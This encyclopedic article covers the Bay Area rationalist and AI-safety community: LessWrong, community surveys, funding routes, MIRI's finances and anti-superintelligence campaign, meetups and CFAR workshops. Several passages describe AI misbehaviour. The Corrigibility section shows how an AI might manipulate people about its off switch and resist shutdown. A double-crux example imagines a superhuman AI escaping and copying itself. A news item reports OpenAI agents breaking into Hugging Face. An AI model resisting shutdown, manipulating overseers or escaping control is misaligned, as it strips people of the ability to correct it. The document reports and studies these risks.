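# Bay Area rationalist and AI-safety institutions: their gatherings, their funders and their split over building advanced AI

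## How a blog became a community in Berkeley

The rationalist community is a loose collection of people and groups that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the internet forum LessWrong and the blogs of Scott Alexander. Its members try to reason more accurately, using probability theory and the psychology of human error, and many of them worry that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction. The community began online, but over time its most committed members gathered in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly in and around Berkeley, where they set up research institutes, workshops and grantmaking bodies. Some went on to build advanced AI in the hope of making it safe, while others now campaign to stop anyone from building it.

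The ideas are older than the blogs. In the 1990s a scattered group of futurists who called themselves Extropians argued by email about life extension, cryonics and machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, joined their mailing list as a teenager. He had dropped out of middle school because of poor health and never attended high school or college. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote to the list.

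In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten it, but later came to think it would probably go badly. The institute moved to the Bay Area in 2005.

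In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. Yudkowsky wrote quickly, and his posts from 2006 to 2009, arranged by theme, became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted contributions up or down. He hoped that some of the people who learned there to give money more deliberately would give it to his institute. MIRI published more than 300 of the posts as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

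One of LessWrong's more effective recruiting tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry arrives at Hogwarts already trained in the scientific method. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered LessWrong's 2013 survey had found the site through the novel. In the 2024 survey the figure was still 22%, and 8 of the 42 respondents who had been around for a year or less had also found the site that way.

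By then much of the conversation had moved elsewhere. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. In 2017, 5,500 people answered his reader survey, while about 300 answered LessWrong's. He took the blog down in 2020, when a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his full name, and opened its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. LessWrong recovered after its software was rebuilt in 2018, and a Berkeley nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, now runs it.

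### What the Sequences argue

Yudkowsky starts from belief. A probability, as he uses the word, measures how strongly a person should expect something given what that person knows. Someone who says "70%" about an election has made a claim that can be well or badly founded, and new evidence should move the number by a definite amount. Bayes' theorem gives the amount. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

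P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

His stock example is a medical test. Suppose 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or just under 8%. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is.

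That error is one of many that psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman, had found people make regularly, and Yudkowsky turned their findings into advice. One of the errors is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as likelier than A alone, although it can't be. The organiser of LessWrong's 2024 census tested readers for it by splitting them into those born on odd and even days of the month. One group gave separate probabilities for a forecast about Trump's tariffs (36.4% on average) and one about spending cuts by DOGE, his cost-cutting office (23.1%). The other group gave a single probability for both coming true (25.9% on average). The combined forecast was rated likelier than the one about spending cuts, but with about a hundred people in each group, a gap of under three points could easily be chance.

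Yudkowsky argued that an emotion can be a reasonable response to the facts, and he rejected the *Star Trek* picture of the rational person as cold.

Yudkowsky's argument about AI builds on his other ideas. He defines intelligence as skill at bringing about outcomes, and that skill does not determine which outcomes a mind will aim for. Human goals came from a particular evolutionary history, so a machine built differently need not share them, however well it understands them. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable machine with the wrong goal would have reason to interfere with people even if it bore them no malice. The field now uses "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

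The problem gets worse if AI improves quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself repeatedly until it became a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky added that people see a vast distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but the two are close together on a scale of all possible minds, and a machine might quickly pass both. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who discuss Yudkowsky's work in their standard textbook on AI, object that some problems are provably hard for any algorithm. If enough of the important ones are, this runaway improvement may never happen.

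Blog readers did something about this partly because the first half of the Sequences had taught them to put numbers on things and then act on them. About eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The obvious worry is that such calculations will justify almost anything if the claimed stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". His reply in the case of AI is that the probability of disaster is not small. Readers who accepted that had a motive to act, and the many who wrote software for a living also had some relevant skills.

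### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety professionals

Rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety professionals are different groups, though outsiders often treat them as one. Rationalists share a set of texts and habits of argument, and a person can be one without giving money away or working on AI. Effective altruists belong to a movement, named in 2011, that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and time. Its founding philosophers, Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, did not come from LessWrong, and respondents to the movement's surveys have ranked global poverty alongside AI and biosecurity as a top priority. AI-safety professionals, some of whom have never read the Sequences, work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, in this setting mostly harm from loss of human control.

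The groups still drew members from one another. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 that had dropped to 8.2%, as the movement found other ways to recruit. Researchers who want to compare the groups poll them separately. In 2024, for example, AE Studio, a software company interested in alignment, sent one questionnaire to alignment researchers and another to effective altruists, and got about 375 replies in all.

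The best evidence of the overlap from the rationalist side is a survey that Alexander began and that, according to *The LessWrong Community Census*, others have continued. The 2024 edition, the latest with published results, drew 279 people, down from 558 the year before and more than 3,000 in 2016. (Another ran from December 2025 into January 2026, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's own index of such work, listed no results for it as of June 2026.) When asked which communities they belonged to, only 45% gave an unqualified yes for LessWrong itself. Of those who answered, 26% said yes to effective altruism and another 31% said "sorta". For AI alignment the figures were 24% and 29%. Roughly half of the respondents therefore claimed some tie to each of these neighbouring groups.

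Half of the respondents lived in the United States, followed by Britain, Canada and Germany at 6 or 7% each. Their mean age was 32, and 92% were male at birth. Well over half worked or studied in computing, with about 37% in practical computing, 15% in AI and 6% in academic computer science. The median respondent expected the singularity by 2040, though a quarter expected it in 2060 or later.

Alexander's readership is much larger and looks a little different. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports 5,975 respondents. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten put the share living in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland at almost 75%. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025), by the pseudonymous organiser of the LessWrong census, reports that 88% of respondents were men, 63% were employees, 9% were self-employed, 11% were students,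 and half had a graduate or professional degree. The mean age was 37.6, but the decimal means little because Alexander rounds ages to the nearest ten years in the public file.

The same readers were split on existential risk from AI. Screwtape counted 17% as extremely worried, 26% as somewhat worried, 22% as neutral and 35% as not very worried or not worried at all. Screwtape translated a five-point scale into these labels, using a good deal of AI-written code, and warns readers to be suspicious of it. Unless the mapping is badly off, fewer than half of the survey's respondents are worried about the issue the community is best known for.

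Everyone in both surveys chose to take part, and keen readers are more likely to do so. In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents said they had written a post good enough for LessWrong's front page, and the organiser did not believe this was true of users in general. The published results give countries but not cities, so they don't show who lives in Berkeley, and 65% of the LessWrong respondents never attend a meetup. The people who staff the Berkeley institutions are a small, and probably untypical, part of the audience the surveys describe.

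### Why Berkeley

The Bay Area had many of the programmers, as well as people who had made fortunes in software and took strange ideas about the future seriously. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute. The institute arrived in 2005 and worked from Silicon Valley for some years. By 2012 it had an office in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, opened in Berkeley that year.

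Others came for their own reasons and settled nearby. The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff later created the largest funder of AI safety, moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013. OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015. In 2016 Stuart Russell opened a centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. Alexander, who had begun his blog while training as a doctor in Michigan, moved west later in the decade. Each arrival made the next one easier to justify, because newcomers could find work, funding, housing and friends nearby. About one in eight respondents to the 2024 census had found a job or an employee through the community.

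Many members thought concentrating in Berkeley was a mistake. Those in other cities complained that Berkeley took their best organisers and left local groups to decline. Rents were very high, which was hardest on people with charity salaries. Some feared for independent judgement, because when the same few hundred people supply a person's work, housing and friendships, it gets harder to disagree with them or report one of them for misconduct. Having so much in one place was also risky because Berkeley sits on an earthquake fault and California's wildfires were getting worse. Defenders answered that research on a new problem moves faster when people can talk in person, and that no other city had the AI companies.

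The institute considered leaving the Bay Area in 2021 but stayed. Complaints about the focus on the Bay Area have also continued. When the organiser of the 2024 census had a language model summarise what respondents liked least about LessWrong, the summary included a Bay Area-centred outlook.

### How money reaches a project

Nearly all of the institutions that these people founded live on gifts, and the gifts travel by routes that need some explaining.

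The community's organizations are usually charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charities have no owners who could take a profit, may not support candidates for office, and may lobby only within limits. They must also publish a yearly return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending and leading staff's pay. Much of what outsiders know about money in this community comes from those forms.

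Registering as a charity takes time and paperwork, so a new project often uses a fiscal sponsor. This is a registered charity that receives and manages donations for a project without charitable status, usually for a fee of several per cent. The project's funding is harder to trace because its income appears in the sponsor's return, mixed with that of the sponsor's other projects.

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account. The donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends recipients later, possibly after many years, because federal law sets no deadline. The organisation that holds the account owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, though it rarely does. Donors can also give shares that have risen in value without owing capital gains tax on them, which suits people who founded or joined a successful company early. When a grant is made, the public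 record may show only the name of the organisation that holds the account.

In regranting, a donor gives a chosen individual a budget, and that person makes grants from it on the donor's behalf. This is meant to make funding faster and to draw on local knowledge. A researcher in Berkeley may know which graduate student deserves three months' rent long before a foundation has read the application. The drawback is that the people a regrantor knows best are friends, colleagues and housemates, which can create conflicts of interest.

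Money can also pass through several of these routes in turn, and adding up every payment then counts the same money more than once. Suppose a donor puts $100,000 into a donor-advised fund, the fund grants it to a fiscal sponsor, and the sponsor keeps a 7% fee and passes the remaining $93,000 to a project. Adding up the three payments gives $293,000 of support for AI safety, more than three times what the project received.

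## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from building AI to opposing it

Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, is the oldest of these organisations. It started with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins and aimed to bring about a benevolent superintelligence as soon as possible. Today it asks governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky at first reasoned that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also see more clearly what was right. If so, any delay in building it meant that people would die whom it could have saved. Within a few years he had decided that greater intelligence did not guarantee better moral judgment, so somebody had to give the machine good goals first. He later set out and rejected his early reasoning in the Sequences.

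The institute therefore took up what Yudkowsky called friendly AI, though it still planned to build the machine itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him when Yudkowsky was a teenager, recalls that he seemed to believe nobody else on the planet was smart enough to do it. Goertzel's recollection appears in *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* profile.

The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started it at Stanford with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and it later moved between San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The speakers included AI researchers, philosophers, futurists and well-known sceptics. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of AI safety's main donors, spoke in 2011 and 2012. Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2012. That December,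 the institute sold the Summit, along with its own name and web domain, to Singularity University, and it renamed itself MIRI the following month. By then it had spun off the Center for Applied Rationality as a separate charity.

Thiel helped pay for the early Summits, and his foundation gave the institute $1,627,000 in all, according to MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, updated on 30 April 2026. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up, two of whom, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at that year's Summit. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, Google bought the company in 2014, and Hassabis now oversees Google's AI work. DT Next also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yudkowsky now wants the law to shut down both DeepMind and OpenAI.

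### The research years

After 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematics. Its researchers doubted that trial and error could make a superintelligence safe, because the first serious error might leave nobody to correct it. They wanted a theory of how such a machine would reason before anyone built one. MIRI (2018) still called itself a "math/CS research nonprofit" in its 2018 fundraiser.

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, for example, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied how to build a machine that will let people switch it off. Suppose the machine picks whatever action it expects to score best, and scores outcomes one way during ordinary work and another way once someone presses the off button. If it expects a higher score after a press, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening someone. If it expects a lower score, it has a reason to keep people away from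 the button. The designers can add a correction that makes the two expected scores equal, so that the machine has no preference either way. But then it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into any new machine it designs. Soares and his colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all of their requirements.

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default, for fear of speeding up AI. By the end of 2020 it was telling supporters that the research push behind this policy had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and proposed that people aim to "die with dignity". Some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke.

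In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced that it had shifted its priorities in 2023 to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. Soares, by then its president, had worked on the technical problem for about ten years. *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes his later book as the point at which he gave up on that route. In 2024 MIRI parted with the team that had done much of its mathematical work, though it still supports a small amount of alignment research.

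### Donors, spending and reserves

The figures here are MIRI's own. Its tax returns come out long after the year they cover, and the public copies do not identify donors. The largest totals among the donors it names are these:

| Donor | Total to 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 |
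| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 |

MIRI counts any matching money a gift attracted in that donor's total, so adding up the totals could count some dollars twice. It also leaves out anyone who did not ask for recognition. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is not listed, although his $10 million gift in early 2026 would put him second.

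Thiel supported MIRI in its early period, but his foundation has given little or nothing in the past five years. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of the research years. It recommended grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each meant to cover two years. Large cryptocurrency gifts followed. In May 2021 MIRI announced one worth $15.6 million from an unnamed donor, its largest gift up to then, and several million dollars' worth of ether from Buterin. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so his 2026 gift continued his earlier support more directly.

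These gifts let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser. Its annual spending between 2019 and 2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, when it had the most staff, and it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. The change of purpose therefore made little difference to the size of its budget, but it did make future income harder to predict. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund publicity (MIRI, 2024).

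A year later the expected reserve was down to $10 million. MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $8 million in 2026: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on running the organisation and $2.3 million on research, now mostly on governance. It wanted two years' reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise another $6 million. It sought $4.4 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar.

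The appeal ran from 1 to 31 December 2025 and brought in a little over half the target. About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, nearly a third of it on the last day. The full match brought the total to $3,402,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The same post elsewhere gives $3,409,437, which does not match the sum of the parts it lists. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the donated money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and Moskovitz's $10 million followed shortly afterwards. Those two people gave about seven times as much as all the December donors. MIRI estimates that its reserves have roughly tripled, and it had announced no new fundraiser on its updates page by September 2026.

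Some prospective donors have asked for a clearer account of how MIRI spends donations. When one reader of the 2025 appeal asked for a list of recent projects with their costs, a MIRI employee replied that the institute publishes some of this information in some years. He wrote that MIRI prefers to keep the freedom to try unusual projects, most of which will not work, and that people who want to pay for a definite product should give it less.

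### The book, the treaty and the video makers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue in it that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore prevent one from being built. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. By MIRI's count, millions of people have watched interviews with one or both of them, including on The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*. The institute spent far more producing and promoting the book than the book earned. Yudkowsky, who had moved to Washington state, trimmed his beard for the book tour and replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap.

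About seven people, counting the two authors, worked on communications at the end of 2025. A separate technical governance team studies what a halt would require. It began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI. Around the time of the book's release, it put an annotated draft treaty online, and later a draft international agreement. In Soares's version of the plan, described in Exame, the United States and China would treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring, because training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop anyone else from going ahead alone. In 2026 the governance team also wrote memos for policymakers, including one that collects Chinese statements in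 favour of coordination.

In July 2026 MIRI helped pay for Plz Don't Kill Us, a residency for video makers at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that the community uses for conferences. The blogger Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, thought of it, and a MIRI employee known as keltan helped to organise it. Nearly 60 residents, many with no experience, lived there free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave.

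The videos did not have to mention AI, and the organisers tried hard to convince residents of this. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report by a journalist who visited twice, Fernandez believed that such a programme turns into an "indoctrination camp" unless its organisers work to prevent it. The organisers also hoped that residents would build audiences who trusted them, and that some would become famous enough to be useful later. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," keltan said.

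During the journalist's second visit, guests at a "torture potluck" party tried unpleasant experiences on one another, and several volunteered for waterboarding. Nobody was hurt. Fernandez told Transformer that the organisers only learned about the waterboarding afterwards.

### Whether the campaign changed minds

The residency is hard to judge, because a popular video about something else shows only that its maker can attract viewers. There is more evidence from Washington. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that several members of Congress had told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, though it did not name them and thought it too early to be confident about the book's effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and has given MIRI about $25,000, says the book directly persuaded Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI could threaten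 human survival.

Casar has acted as though he believes it. On 10 August 2026 he led a group of members of Congress asking for public hearings with the heads of the big AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026), although their letter also complained about lost jobs. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders backed a bill to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *'This Is an Emergency'*).

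Soares also found representatives more willing to listen. He told *Intelligencer*, as quoted by thezvi, that a meeting planned with one representative that autumn ended up drawing about six, who asked basic questions such as how much time was left. It seemed to him that they were asking for the first time.

But hundreds of OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face over the summer, and in September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* ties the rise in concern to Coxon's message. A policy adviser interviewed there said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher, though Soares had already spoken to some. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous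 year. A year-old book is a poor explanation for such a sudden jump. It may still have prepared a few people, Casar among them, to take the news seriously, but nobody has compared its readers with similar people who never read it.

The new attention had also produced little policy. In mid-September, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, found almost no substantive response from the government and quoted President Trump as having no concerns about extinction. Yudkowsky had told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty.

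Critics attack both the argument and the people making it. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk* magazine, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and objected that their conclusions had not changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining hand-coded programs very unlike today's trained networks. The MIRI employee who had answered the donor replied that the argument never depended on the type of program, and that trained systems are harder to make safe because nobody fully understands them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and otherwise resembles a religious argument.

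The *New York Times* reporter who profiled Yudkowsky thought there was essentially no chance of stopping AI by treaty. He also noted that some of Yudkowsky's followers want a more polished spokesman, because Yudkowsky can be arrogant and abrasive. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on communications, told the staff at a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys". CJ later explained to Transformer that the people warning about AI seem too close to the industry and use its products more than anyone else CJ knows.

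## Meetups, shared houses and rationality workshops

Most readers of the blogs never deal with MIRI or any other institute. Those who want to meet other rationalists often start at an ACX meetup in a park or café, marked by a sign.

### Meetups Everywhere

Twice a year Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), asks readers to hold meetups in their own cities and publishes a list of them called Meetups Everywhere. Volunteers fill in a web form with a place, a time and an email address. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), Alexander writes that anyone who can do this and then show up has the minimum skill required. The blog advertises one meetup per city, so if several people volunteer, Alexander or his coordinator, Skyler, whose title is Meetups Czar, picks one. Organisers commit to a single event, though Alexander suggests that they ask during it if anyone wants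 to run a regular group.

Astral Codex Ten's latest list, *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), shows meetups planned in more than 180 cities. *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) gives the same figure for the previous autumn. Volunteers had arranged meetups in 170 cities in August 2021 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021), so the network has grown very little in five years.

Attendance is harder to estimate. Alexander tells organisers to expect anywhere from nobody to over a hundred people. He counted 1,476 people across the 2019 round, when the blog was still called Slate Star Codex, and 339 people joined mailing lists (Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019)). He didn't know how many of those would become regulars. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of an earlier round in 43 cities, gives a mean attendance of 16.7 and a range from 3 to about 50. Most attendees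 were between 20 and 35, and at the five meetups that kept count, at least 78% were men.

Some organisers do not know whether anyone will come. The Baghdad host for spring 2026 asked people to contact him first because nobody had come to his several earlier attempts. The Beijing host did not know whether the city had any readers. In Sydney, 10 to 30 people usually attend. Skyler recalls that a meetup in Cavendish, Vermont, which has a population of about 1,500, once drew around ten people. That may be the highest share of any town he has data on. Another organiser in a town of that size told Astral Codex Ten readers that the attendees were himself, his wife and a man from 400 miles away, and that it was a good experience, though he has not held another.

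These organisers are unpaid, but Skyler can reimburse them for food, drinks and nametags. Alexander warned in 2026 that reimbursements would probably arrive more slowly than the year before. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, lends its Lighthaven campus for the Berkeley meetup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*.

The events are open to everyone, and Alexander tells readers they are welcome even if they hate the blog. One reader asked whether that included people permanently banned from LessWrong. On Astral Codex Ten, Skyler answered that he had "a bunch of conflicted feelings" about the invitation. It brings in hesitant people who then enjoy themselves, and he has argued with organisers who wanted to keep some people out. But an organiser with good reason to exclude someone has to go against the open invitation, usually without any training.

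### A week in Berkeley

A newcomer to the Berkeley area could in principle go to a gathering most nights of the week. *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025* (Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape, 2024) includes a taco night, Thursday dinners near the university, brunch at a Thai temple and a monthly meetup in San Francisco. David Friedman hosts dinners at his home in San Jose. The three compilers started the index because they thought the community had "an entry problem". Many of the groups listed elsewhere had stopped meeting, the previous index had disappeared, and conversation had moved to private chat servers. They also warned that organisers mostly don't advertise AI-safety events, so the best way to find out about one is to know somebody.

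The weekly reading group at Lighthaven is easier to find, because its hosts announce it on LessWrong. Two high-school newspaper reporters visited on 28 October 2025 and described the evening in M-Chronicle's *The Church of AI*. The group usually reads from Yudkowsky's Sequences or highlights from LessWrong, but that week's text was a guide to interior decorating, with advice on air purifiers and light bulb brightness. People discussed it in small groups, one of which soon turned to the idea of piping food into homes like water, which its members liked. After the pizza arrived, everyone went on talking in the kitchen.

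Matt Kinkele, a network engineer, told the reporters that other people say he thinks too hard about his lighting, but fellow attendees congratulate him on it. He carried a badge reading "P(doom) > 25%". P(doom) is the community's shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Another attendee, Elijah Ravitz-Campbell, guessed that someone in the room would put it at 95% or more. Ravitz-Campbell didn't share such views and came partly for the company.

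Each December the community also holds a Secular Solstice, a winter festival for people who mostly don't believe in God. Raymond Arnold, who later joined the LessWrong team, organised the first one in New York in 2011, and the Bay Area soon had its own. The evening consists of songs and speeches. Organisers put out the lights as the speeches turn to death and the ways humanity might fail, then, after a pause in the dark, turn them back on for songs about what people could still achieve. The Bayesian Choir, named after Bayes' theorem, practises for the event every autumn. The choir normally meets every other Sunday near North Oakland and accepts anyone who can match a pitch.

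People who disagree about AI also meet at such events. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco*, a radio report from October 2026, describes a Sunday picnic in a park on the San Francisco waterfront. Dony Christie, a community organiser, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wondered why staff from the two companies couldn't meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came over the afternoon. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, saw safety as an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who was sitting in the same circle and had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty, who had just turned down a job at Amazon for an AI-safety fellowship at a third of the pay, wanted companies to be regulated like the keepers of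 dangerous animals.

Someone who builds AI agents and someone who pickets an AI company spent an afternoon hearing each other's reasons, though nobody on the blanket had the power to make a deal between the companies.

### Group houses

A group house is a home that several unrelated adults rent together, and rationalists in the Bay Area have filled dozens of them over the years. The simplest reason for sharing was rent. A programmer could perhaps afford to live alone in Berkeley, but a junior charity employee usually couldn't. Many arrivals were also young, single and new to California, and had moved to be near people they had met only online. Living together gave them company without anyone having to organise an event.

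Newcomers can look for a room on an online housing board for rationalists and effective altruists, or in a spreadsheet of houses. Philippon and colleagues think it works better to ask around, because residents fill so many rooms through people they know. This lets residents choose people they expect to get on with, but makes it harder for someone who arrives without friends to find a room. Houses were also social groups. In 2017 Elizabeth Garrett organised the Rationalist House Games, a competition between them, apparently with the support of the Center for Applied Rationality.

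A hypothetical example shows how housing, friendship and work came to overlap. A programmer from Ohio attends a workshop in California and makes friends there. One of them tells her about an opening at an AI-safety charity, and another has a spare room. Within a few months her colleagues are her housemates' friends, and someone she cooks with may be advising a donor on whether to renew her employer's grant. Each step helped her, but if she falls out with her manager, she may find it awkward to go home.

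Residents and their guests praise the company, and sometimes the houses themselves. Kinkele loves visiting them because the lighting is good. In 2017 Duncan Sabien, then an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, complained that people in ordinary group houses made vague plans together and didn't carry them out. He proposed a Berkeley house called Dragon Army, whose members would commit a good deal of time to one another, keep up shared routines and follow a single leader, Sabien himself. Some readers were enthusiastic, but others objected that this gave one person too much power over people who would find it hard to leave. The house opened, and Sabien later published a mixed assessment of it. Most houses have had the opposite problem, with nobody in charge of the dishes or of deciding who has to move out. Abuse by residents or guests is a separate, more serious problem, and informal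 households are badly equipped to investigate it.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

Many of the people who filled these houses had first come to California for a workshop. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches people to reason better, but it began as a narrower response to a problem Yudkowsky had noticed, that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at his institute since 2008, volunteered to work on this problem, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. She and others tried out a week-long camp and then a longer one that summer. They registered a charity as the Feynman Foundation in July 2011 and renamed it CFAR a year later. CFAR's founding is usually dated to 2012, and its founders were Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith.

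By early 2020 CFAR had run about sixty retreats of four days or more. It puts their total attendance at about 1,900, counting some people more than once.

The format has hardly changed. About 25 participants arrive at a large house on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. They usually share bedrooms, eat together, and work in pairs during classes. They spend the first two days learning many techniques and the rest of the time applying them. A trigger-action plan, for example, ties an intention to a specific cue, such as "when I sit down at my desk, I'll open the letter I have been avoiding". To use the inner simulator, a person imagines that a plan has failed and notices whether the failure surprises them. If it doesn't, the plan needs work. In a newer exercise called Questing, one person spends about ten minutes on their own problem while a "sidekick" helps as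 directed, and then they swap.

CFAR's workshops cost $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. When CFAR relaunched them in 2025, it set prices ranging from $2,000, for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year, to $5,000, for those earning more than $170,000. The income threshold for the top rate is somewhat higher for people with dependants. The fee covers food and lodging, and anyone who regrets coming can ask for a refund two weeks after returning home. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or speak to a psychiatrist first, because many kinds of intensive retreat may bring on an episode.

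### Double crux, step by step

CFAR's best-known technique, double crux, is for two people who disagree. A belief is a crux for someone's opinion if changing her mind about the belief would also change her opinion. A double crux is a belief that is a crux for both people but that only one of them holds. If they can find one, they can stop arguing about their original disagreement and look into that belief instead.

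Gunasekaran and Callender's disagreement can illustrate this, though they did not do it at the picnic. Let A be the claim that companies may keep developing advanced AI as long as security improves. Callender rejects A. He told Marketplace that a superhuman system would break out once and then it would be "game over". Suppose he said he would accept A if people could contain such an escape and learn from it, and Gunasekaran said she would give up A if the first escape really were final. Their double crux would then be B, the claim that people could recover from the first escape of a superhuman AI.

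They can now ask narrower questions, such as whether the system could copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could shut those computers down. If they still disagree, they look for a crux beneath B in the same way, and continue until they reach something one of them can look up or test. Even if neither changes their mind, each should then know what the other's opinion depends on.

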